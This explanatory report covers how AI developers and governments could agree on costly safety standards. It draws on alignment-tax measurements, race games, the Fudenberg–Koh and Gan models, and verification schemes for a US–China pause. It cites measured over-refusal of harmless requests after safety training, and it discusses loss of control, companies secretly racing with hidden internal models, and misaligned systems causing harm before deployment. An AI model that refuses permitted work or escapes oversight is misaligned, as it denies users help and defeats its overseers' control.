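# How AI developers and governments could agree on safety standards that cost them speed

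## What a costly safety standard is, and why rivals would need to agree on one

A costly safety standard is a shared rule that makes artificial intelligence (AI) safer, but also less capable, slower to develop or more expensive to develop. Companies could agree on such a rule among themselves, and so could states. The companies that matter most are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable AI models. A frontier developer that takes a costly precaution alone may lose customers, investors or its technical lead to a rival that skips it. A state that slows its own AI industry may similarly worry about falling behind a rival state.

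One candidate standard is outside testing, in which independent assessors would examine a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer could release or sell it. A rule on readable reasoning would require developers to build models whose written reasoning people can follow. A limit on training compute would cap the computation used to train a single model. In a monitored pause, rivals would stop building more capable models for a time and let inspectors confirm that they had stopped. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) lists compute controls and a global moratorium among the proposals for avoiding a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks.

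### The safety tax

Researchers call the extra cost of building an AI system safely the safety tax, or alignment tax. (Alignment is the work of making a system behave as people intend.) LessWrong's *alignment tax*, an entry on a discussion site about AI risk, describes two extremes. With "No Tax", an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With "Max Tax", alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness. The entry places the likely tax somewhere in between.

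Jan Leike, then head of a safety team at OpenAI, described three burdens of aligning a model in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post in circulation by January 2023. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the model. A development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate a model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time from the end of a model's initial training until it is aligned well enough to release.

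Leike gave rough numbers for each. He measured a performance tax as the extra computation an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one, so a model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 per cent. He guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, cost 5 to 20 per cent as much to develop as its predecessor, GPT-3. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, and OpenAI could later do similar work in three by reusing data and code. Leike doubted that this saving would last, because more capable models would eventually need new techniques. The tax can also be negative. On average, people who compared answers preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. In such cases a developer has a commercial reason to do the alignment work even without an agreement.

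Later experiments have found larger taxes. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, on 1,000 examples of how to handle harmful requests. The original model gave harmful answers to 60.4 per cent of the test questions and averaged 63.40 per cent on three tests of mathematics and science. Training on examples with long written reasoning cut harmful answers to 30.8 per cent and the test average to 56.31. Training on examples with blunt refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8 per cent, but the test average fell to 32.49, lower than the model had scored before it was trained to reason. The safety training took only ten to fifteen minutes on eight chips, so almost the whole tax was lost performance rather than money or time.

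According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with such a tax. One is to get developers to accept it, either by persuading them individually or by helping groups coordinate so that all their members accept it. The other is to reduce it, by favouring kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align.

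*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit the loss of reasoning ability from safety training. At each training step, its method removes the part of the safety adjustment that would directly worsen the model's reasoning. On a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the average safety score rose from 44.03 to 92.80, while the average on general tests fell only from 65.50 to 64.82. However, that same safety-trained model refused 47.67 per cent of harmless test requests, against 4.67 per cent for the original. Further training on harmless requests reduced refusals to 22.33 per cent but made the model slightly less safe. Much of the loss had shifted from reasoning to usefulness, and a customer with a legitimate question would still notice it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concluded that earlier methods reduced the loss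 but left a slight drawback.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt a technique when it is simple to add and barely reduces general ability. Research that reduces the tax also leaves rivals with less to agree about. They need a costly standard only for the part of the tax that research has not yet removed.

### Three meanings of "inefficient"

Critics of a safety standard often call it inefficient, but the word covers three different complaints.

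By definition, a costly safety standard makes development slower or more expensive than unsafe development. This counts against a standard only if the added safety is worth less than the time and money lost.

A more serious complaint is that a standard is wasteful, meaning that another rule would give the same safety with less sacrifice. In tests by Sun and colleagues, STAR-1, an older training method, left the same DeepSeek model less safe than SAVeR² did (82.77 against 92.80) and weaker on general tests (61.46 against 64.82). A standard that prescribed STAR-1 would give up performance without gaining safety, at least on these measures, which come from the developers of the competing method and leave out the cost of training. A standard can also be wasteful if it applies a good precaution too broadly. The forum post *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive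 safeguards for the fewer than 1 per cent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If a safeguard doubles the cost of a task, using it everywhere adds 100 per cent to the bill, while using it on one task in a hundred adds 1 per cent. This assumes that somebody can recognise the dangerous tasks in advance and that rivals could check each other's sorting. Checking the sorting may be harder than checking that a safeguard is always on, so competitors might accept some waste in return for a rule they can check.

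One objection to standards is lock-in, where a standard survives because nobody gains by switching alone. Game theorists call such a situation an equilibrium, and it may not be good for anyone in it. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of USB connectors, where a manufacturer that departs from the standard ends up with a product that fits few devices. That would be true even if the new connector were better. Lock-in can keep a poor safety standard in place after a better one appears, and it can also keep every developer racing when all of them would prefer to slow down.

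### Why one developer may not pay alone

In most industries, customers, courts and regulators push companies to make safe products. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that these pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers can rarely judge how safe a model is. Much of the possible harm would fall on people who are not customers, and a disaster could be too large for any company or insurer to cover. Competition weakens safety further, because a developer that cuts its safety work can expect to gain on its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut theirs.

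Leike thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who use a model through a software interface can easily switch suppliers. He gave the example of DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator with cautious safeguards, which was less widely adopted than the less restricted Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. He added that the products also differed in other ways.

The argument depends on how valuable speed is. Askell and colleagues conceded that being first is not always an advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also asked why pharmaceutical companies, which gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market pressure have already made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

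### A game with two developers

A simple game shows what agreement would have to achieve. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast without first seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented and represent everything a developer cares about, including profit and the risk of disaster.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 4 each | developer 0, rival 3 |
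| **Developer is fast** | developer 3, rival 0 | 2 each |

Each developer prefers to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, and otherwise prefers to race. If the rival is careful, being careful yields 4 and being fast yields 3. If the rival is fast, being careful yields 0 and being fast yields 2. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, and it has two equilibria, one in which both developers are careful and one in which both are fast.

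A developer's choice therefore depends on what it expects of its rival. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to its rival being careful. Care has an expected payoff of 4*p*, and speed has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Care does at least as well when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is at least 2/3. A developer that puts the chance at 60 per cent expects 2.4 from care and 2.6 from speed, so it will race even though it would prefer that both developers be careful.

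Now suppose that being first is worth more, so that a fast developer facing a careful one gets 5 instead of 3. Being fast is now better against a careful rival (5 rather than 4) and still better against a fast one (2 rather than 0). The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust no longer helps, because even a developer that is certain its rival will be careful does better by racing.

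One source of such payoffs is that safety can be a public good, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid for it and which one party's use does not diminish. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues observe in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that the benefits of AI safety spread widely while its costs fall on the company that takes the precautions. Each company or state is then tempted to free ride, relying on others' precautions and skipping its own. As an exception, they allow that a state with enough resources and enough at stake may supply a public good by itself because it gains from doing so whatever others do. Economists call such actors a privileged group. In the first version of the game, the lone careful developer's payoff would have to rise from 0 to above 2 to make care the better choice whatever the rival does. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers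 acting alone may still set off further racing.

### OpenAI's conditions for cooperation

The OpenAI post with the USB example appeared on 10 July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. It is now mainly of historical interest as a record of what a leading developer thought would make cooperation possible. It condensed the argument of Askell and colleagues into five conditions, each of which matches a quantity in the game. High trust means a high probability *p*, which developers could raise by disclosing what they spend on safety or by working together on safety benchmarks. Shared upside is the payoff when both developers are careful. Low exposure means a careful developer loses little if its rival is fast. Low advantage means a fast developer gains little from a careful rival, and shared downside means the outcome is bad for both if both race.

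With the first set of invented payoffs, the four conditions about payoffs have equal effects, since a one-point change in any of them (4 to 5, 0 to 1, 3 to 2, or 2 to 1) lowers the trust a developer needs from 2/3 to 1/2. Their effects differ in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual care becomes an equilibrium there only when its payoff, currently 4, is at least as high as the payoff for racing against a careful rival, currently 5, so the first must rise or the second must fall. A penalty of 2 on a developer that races while its rival holds back would restore the assurance game, if somebody could detect the racing and collect the penalty. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect, because rivals can reward care and retaliate against racing. Askell and colleagues noted that very rapid progress would weaken this effect, because the contest would then be closer to a single round.

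OpenAI illustrated the conditions with cases from other industries, some of which relied on public authority. The European Union's RoHS directive made lead-free solder a condition of sale, so electronics makers could switch to it without fear of being undercut there. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. Askell and colleagues suggested that it has done better than a comparable programme in the chemicals industry because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions. Manufacturers have a reason to follow the USB standard without a regulator, because it makes their products compatible with others. Safety has no obvious equivalent, since a carelessly built model can plug into a customer's software as easily as a carefully built one.

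### Which game, and what evidence could settle it

Writers on AI disagree about which of the two games developers and states are in. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which no party can slow down alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds the same structure in the argument for racing, but replies that this argument overstates the gains from winning and understates the dangers. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between the United States and China to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their view, a technology powerful enough to justify a race would also bring a high risk of war, loss of control or the end of democratic government, so each state would prefer not to build it if the other held back. This conclusion depends on the assumption that both governments see the danger this way.

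Even then, agreement could fail. In their own example, a US government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds, because it would need to be more than 90 per cent sure of Chinese restraint to hold back. The answer may also depend on what the agreement covers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

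Formal models and laboratory experiments address different parts of this dispute. Formal models show what rational rivals would do if the risks and rewards were a given size, but they can't establish the actual sizes. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, for example, describes a model in which each competitor divides its spending between safety and performance. Laboratory experiments test whether players behave as the models predict, though for small stakes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) both use a race in which unsafe development is faster every round but adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. The second has language models play the race.

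Past treaties provide evidence on whether competitors have kept costly rules and what it took to check compliance. Standards bodies provide evidence on how long agreement takes and whether the agreed rule is the best one available. Antitrust law determines which agreements companies may make, since a joint decision to slow down can resemble a cartel. The conduct of AI companies and governments is the most direct evidence on whether anyone will give up speed under pressure, but it covers only a few years. It includes appeals from inside the industry for pacing, meaning deliberately slower development that lets safety work keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a statement on pacing that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies issued in July 2026.

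## Models of two companies that choose how fast to develop

The game between a careful and a fast developer used invented payoffs that each combined several factors. Formal models separate these factors, such as the profit from a lead, the chance of a disaster and the pace of safety research, so people can dispute them one at a time.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that later work on AI races refers back to. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at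 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

Surprisingly, disaster can become more likely when the teams know more about their capabilities. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2. If neither team knows either team's capability, the formulas give a disaster risk of zero, because the extra risk from cutting safety cancels out the better chance of winning. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 per cent, because a weak team cuts its safety to stay in the race. If both capabilities are public, the risk is 42 per cent, because the stronger team keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. For example, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3.

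Ignorance is always the safest of the three conditions, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity (*e*) is low and skill (µ) matters little. When *e* and µ are both 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent with private knowledge, 67 per cent with public knowledge and 50 per cent with no knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI teams were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

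In this model, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot revise it. A team can therefore use knowledge about a rival to decide how fast to develop, but not to detect a broken promise or respond to one. An agreement to slow down depends on teams being able to detect violations and respond to them.

### Companies that can change speed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two companies that can change their development speed at any moment. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the fastest it can go). A company's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year at full speed adds one unit. The frontier is the higher of the two companies' capabilities.

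A safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both companies face a hazard λ of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, even if only one of them had crossed the threshold. The hazard continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with the frontier, because the dangerous model still exists.

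Until a disaster happens, company *i* earns profit at the rate exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), where *A*ᵢ is its own capability and *A*ⱼ is its rival's. Here α is how fast its own progress raises its profit, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when both advance equally. Each company discounts future profit at a rate *r*. Development has no direct cost, and the companies count a disaster only as lost profit. If they also cared about harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

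The analysis focuses on two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both companies develop at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, companies that are tied race until they reach the safety threshold, then advance along it at speed *g*. If they are somewhat above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If one company is behind, it races to close the gap. The leader may race a little further, but then it normally waits for its rival or for safety to catch up.

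Which profile can be an equilibrium depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and the racing profile is not.

Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − *g* units of capability a year. If both companies speed up, each company's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), and the lower cutoff is the hazard that just offsets this gain. If only one company speeds up, its profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)α, and the upper cutoff is the hazard that just offsets that gain. When the danger increases with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make joint racing worth the same.

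### A worked example

Suppose that α = 0.5, β = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, with time in years. These values are invented. Both companies start level with each other, exactly at the safety threshold, and the hazard above the threshold is constant.

If both pace, each gains half a unit of capability a year, so profits grow at 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1 a year. At a discount rate of 0.3, future profits are worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times current annual profit. If both race, profits grow at 0.2 a year, but the hazard λ works like extra discounting, so future profits are worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + λ), or 1/(0.1 + λ), times current annual profit. The two values are equal at λ = 0.1, and when λ is higher, both companies earn more if both pace.

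However, this does not make pacing an equilibrium. Take a hazard of 0.15, which is about a 14 per cent chance of disaster in a year, and suppose that each company must fix its speed for ever. Joint pacing is worth 5 to each company and joint racing is worth 4. But if one company races while its rival paces, its profit grows at 0.35 a year because its lead keeps growing. That is worth 1/(0.3 + 0.15 − 0.35) = 10, even after allowing for the hazard. The company left behind shares the danger without the profit and gets 2. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so both companies race.

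Companies can still sustain pacing if each can respond when the other starts racing. Suppose that each company paces for as long as both have paced, and races for ever after any breach. If the rival notices at once, a company that starts racing gets 4, the value of joint racing, instead of the 5 it would get by continuing to pace. The threat to race for ever is credible, because a company whose rival will do so gets 4 by racing and only 2 by pacing. For the same reason, mutual racing is also an equilibrium at this hazard, so the companies are again in an assurance game.

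At a hazard of 0.25, the upper cutoff in this example, racing against a rival that never responds is worth only 5, the same as pacing. Above that cutoff, a company does better by pacing even without the threat that its rival will respond. But a high hazard does not guarantee restraint. If two companies are level and one is certain to race, the other cannot lower the danger by slowing down, because its rival sets the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh rule out the racing profile at high hazards only because a company with a lead would do better to wait for a while at the safety threshold.

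Whether the two companies race also depends on where they start. If they are already above the threshold, they have to stop and wait, giving up growth while the danger continues. With these numbers and a hazard of 0.15, waiting together beats racing only if safety will catch up within about a year; otherwise they race. An agreement that would hold early in a race may therefore fail later, when the danger is just as great but the wait is longer.

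When *r* + λ is less than α, as it is here (0.45 against 0.5), there is also an equilibrium in which the companies take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. Two companies that cooperate perfectly for profit may therefore choose a plan that still exposes everyone to a disaster.

### Hidden models and late discovery

In the models so far, each company immediately sees what its rival is doing. In reality, a developer may use an AI system internally for months before outsiders learn of it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which a company's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time and affect profit and danger only once the company deploys them.

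If a company secretly switches from pacing to racing, it builds a lead equal to (1 − *g*) times the delay before its rival can react. The rival can then race too, but it cannot undo the lead. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay is. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay because it does not depend on the threat that the rival will race in response. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every hazard level.

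The table applies these results to the worked example. Its last column gives the longest hidden period at which pacing can still be an equilibrium.

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | One races, rival never responds | Longest hidden period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 5 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.9 | 5 | any |

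The lengths in years follow from invented numbers, so they aren't estimates for real companies. The more useful result is the pattern that the less danger companies perceive, the faster they would have to discover a breach.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with continuing access to a developer's systems, could shorten the delay. Their example is METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The threat works only if the news reaches the rival, so an evaluator that reports only to the developer's own board would not help in this respect. The model may also understate the danger of secrecy, because undeployed systems are harmless in it, whereas a badly aligned system could do damage inside the company that built it even before deployment.

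This need not contradict the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two models concern different information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are and can adjust only a single choice. In the later model, companies learn whether a rival is keeping to the agreed speed and can punish it if it is not. A monitoring scheme might well provide both kinds of information, and neither model measures the combined effect.

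Faster discovery does not always help, either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models two companies that each advance at a constant speed until they stop for good. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so it ends once both have stopped. When each company sees immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain point, because each knows that its rival will stop in response. When they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

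In the next version of the model, each company is unsure whether its rival is the kind that never stops. This leaves two ways to cooperate. Both companies can stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. If companies find out faster whether a rival has stopped, stopping first works better, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But finding out faster can also make an agreed date fail, because each company is tempted to keep going briefly to check that the other has really stopped.

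In one numerical example, each of two companies sees about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. If news about the other company takes an average of three units of time to arrive, stopping together is one equilibrium and racing to disaster is another. If it takes one and a half units, racing is the only equilibrium. If it takes half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and endless racing between two companies willing to stop becomes unlikely. Such low trust is enough only because the example assumes a hazard so extreme that racing companies would last an average of one unit of time before disaster. Still, a modest improvement in monitoring could undo a fragile agreement, although a large one could make it secure.

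### More than two companies

Several companies compete at the frontier of AI, and a threat that works between two of them may not work among five. One of Fudenberg and Koh's results extends to any number of companies. If every company sees immediately when another stops, each can expect the rest to follow in turn, until only one remains and it prefers to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh make this argument only for perfect monitoring. If companies learn of each other's decisions after a delay, each additional company is another that could be racing without the others knowing.

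*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between AI companies and varies how many take part. Each company divides its computing power between research on capabilities, research on safety and service to customers. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster caused by any company destroys what every company has at stake. In the main scenario, three racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent. Without such a rule, the risk is 53 per cent with two companies and 81 per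 cent with four or five.

In that comparison, total danger at a given pace stays the same however many companies there are. Gan also considered the case where each additional company adds its own danger. The effect on each company's pace is then less clear, and companies may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises as the number of companies goes from one to five in every case he calculated.

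These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the commercial contest so that three companies would choose to race at the assumed pace. If the risk at full speed were 25 per cent, the common rule would lower it to 3.8 per cent. If it were below about 12 per cent, the assumed pace would not be an equilibrium, however strong the contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for the risk of catastrophe, but these are overall estimates, and the risk should be higher if development goes at full speed.

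Gan also considered what happens if only one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule. The other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would bring if it bound all three. He concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

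Gan's conclusion is harsher than Fudenberg and Koh's, largely because each company in his model picks one research share and keeps it throughout. No company can slow down on condition that others do, or speed up in response to a breach. His result resembles the fixed-speed version of the worked example, where racing alone was worth 10. He acknowledges that strategies which change over time could alter the outcome. The two models suggest that a pledge achieves little unless companies can notice a breach and respond to it.

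One arrangement in Gan's model slows the race without a rule on speed. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its own research added. The companies would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies release findings late and keep some research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read whatever the companies publish.

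### When safety research does not keep up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the companies do, so a pause always improves safety. A faster rise also makes agreement easier. If *g* in the worked example rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.10. At a hazard of 0.15, it would no longer be an equilibrium for both companies to race. This suggests that outside funding for safety research could both reduce the danger directly and reduce what companies give up by waiting.

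In Gan's model, delay helps because safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later stage less dangerous. But a slower company also spends more months with a dangerous system. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, this added exposure would outweigh any benefit of delay, and even a common rule would not slow development. A pause would be pointless, for example, if researchers could learn how to control a more capable model only by building it.

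Better safety research may also encourage companies to go faster. When Gan made safety research 25 per cent more productive, the risk at the original pace fell from 75 to 63 per cent. But the companies then raised their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, which raised the risk to 66 per cent. They responded similarly when each had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 per cent. They moved computing power from customers to capability research, and the risk fell only to 54 per cent. Combining the same safety spending with a common rule on speed reduced the risk to 4 per cent.

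### When the disaster does not hit everyone alike

If a disaster caused by one company would ruin both, each has a reason to care how the other behaves. But each also gains less from being careful alone, since it can still lose everything through the other's mistake. In Gan's main scenario, which has three companies, each takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed creates, because the other two bear the rest.

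Many AI accidents would hurt some companies more than others. A company that sold a faulty product might face lawsuits and lose customers, leaving its competitors better off. In the experimental race in *Humans Are More Diverse*, for instance, only the winner or tied winners can suffer the setback. Such harm gives a company a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do, but it also gives those rivals less reason to hold back in return, because they do not share the loss. The models of shared disaster therefore apply best to the worst dangers, such as losing control of a very capable system, and are a poor guide to ordinary product safety.

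### Minimum standards that lower safety

Companies that cannot keep an agreement on their own may want a regulator to impose one. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a model to show that a badly placed minimum standard can make a product less safe than no standard. The two companies in the model are partners in a supply chain rather than rivals. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as health care or law.

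The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of the two companies. The generalist then decides how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist sees the result, adds its own investment and sells the product. Better performance and better safety both increase revenue, which the companies share. Either company may decline to take part.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without regulation the generalist brings safety up to 6 and the specialist raises it to 10. The regulator then requires the specialist to reach at least 9, which the product already exceeds. The generalist can now stop at 3, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference to sell anything. The finished product has a safety level of 9 instead of 10, and the specialist has paid for 6 points of safety instead of 4. Before the rule, the generalist had a reason not to stop at 3, because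 the specialist would still have added only 4, and a product at 7 would have earned both companies less.

A standard backfires in this way only when it is weak, meaning at or below the level the companies would have reached without it. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak standard on the specialist will backfire if the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, costs rise with the square of investment, and work on one attribute does not make the other too much more expensive. Weak standards on both companies can also backfire, but a standard on the generalist alone cannot.

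Sufficiently strong standards on both companies, the generalist and the specialist, can raise safety and leave both better off. Without such standards, each company invests less than would be best for the pair, because it pays the whole cost of its own effort but receives only part of the revenue. A binding rule lets the generalist invest more, knowing that the specialist will also contribute. If the standard is too high, however, one company may drop out, and then there will be no product.

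The model leaves out competition between generalists, so it cannot show whether a safety standard would hold under that competition. It also assumes that the specialist can always add safety, though Laufer and colleagues note that adapting an AI model for better performance can in practice weaken the safety its original developer built in. The result still matters for any agreement among frontier developers, because if they accept a low standard and leave the rest to the businesses that use their models, the total amount of safety work may shrink.

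### Changing the payoffs through taxes

In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article in the SMU Law Review, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose using the American tax code instead of direct regulation. They argue that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe, because they keep the rewards while society bears the gravest risks. American policymakers are reluctant to impose rules that would slow only American firms. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel therefore recommend a tax credit for AI safety research and incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety programmes.

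These measures would act on different parts of the models. A research credit makes safety work cheaper, which could raise *g* if the results are useful to everyone, but it doesn't change the profit from a lead. In Gan's model, companies responded to cheaper safety partly by going faster. Taking back tax benefits could reduce the reward for racing. If it lowered α in the worked example from 0.5 to 0.4, the cutoffs would fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.05 and 0.20. At a hazard of 0.08, where racing had been the only equilibrium, pacing would become possible too. This would work only if the tax authority could tell which developers were unsafe, and it would impose costs on American firms that foreign rivals might escape. The article sets out to answer this last objection.

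*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* presents a model in which a small subsidy to a single company can reduce overall safety. Subsidizing a company that is behind brings it closer to the leader and intensifies the race. Subsidizing the more safety-conscious company can also reduce safety, because its rivals may take more risks to catch up. The paper's summary suggests that a discount for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than simply changing prices.

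## Models of two states that agree to pause

A government can order all of its own AI companies to slow down, so the companies need not trust one another, but it cannot order companies abroad to do the same. If two rival governments both want to slow down, they need an agreement that each will keep without a court to enforce it.

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends such an agreement, called Plan A, but does not predict it. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They let AI advance under shared limits until it reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and then pause for five years.

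Under Plan A, each state declares its computing power. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, companies train models only in audited facilities, and each side opens its research to the other. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a state training AI on the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if both states let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

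Astral Codex Ten argues that China might accept a pause because it would otherwise expect to lose the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The post also argues that the deal could not last forever, because relations between the two states may break down, and better chips and algorithms will eventually make it possible to train a dangerous AI on hardware that is easy to hide.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models whether two states would keep to a pause of this kind. The race starts and finishes at the same points as in Gan's model of competing companies. The main example is a 36-month pause at the start of the race, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering but is less capable than in Plan A's pause.

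### How a follower catches up

In the model, one state leads and the other follows. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or picking up methods developed in the leading state. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. A leader that pauses therefore stays ahead for longer than one would expect from the size of its lead.

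Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is 60 points ahead when it stops and the follower is initially gaining 10 points a month, 8 from diffusion and 2 from its own research. The follower would need about 12 months to catch up, twice as long as its initial speed implies, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows. Once the follower has closed half the gap, diffusion adds only 4 points a month, and near the end almost all of its progress comes from its own research. In general, the catch-up time is ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ, where *G* is the initial gap, *a* is the follower's own monthly progress and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month.

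Gan took a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. Gan's model reproduces those times only if diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share, and it depends heavily on the assumed lead. In a simpler version of the model with constant research speeds, the share is 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead.

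The leader can also lengthen the catch-up time. Halving diffusion, for example through better protection of algorithms, adds 2.9 months in the full model. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as hardware restrictions might, adds 1.5 months.

### When only one state slows down

If both states race, the model gives an 80 per cent chance of a global catastrophe. The leader can reduce this to 29 per cent by pausing alone for 12 months and using its research computing for safety work. It cannot pause for longer without letting the follower overtake it.

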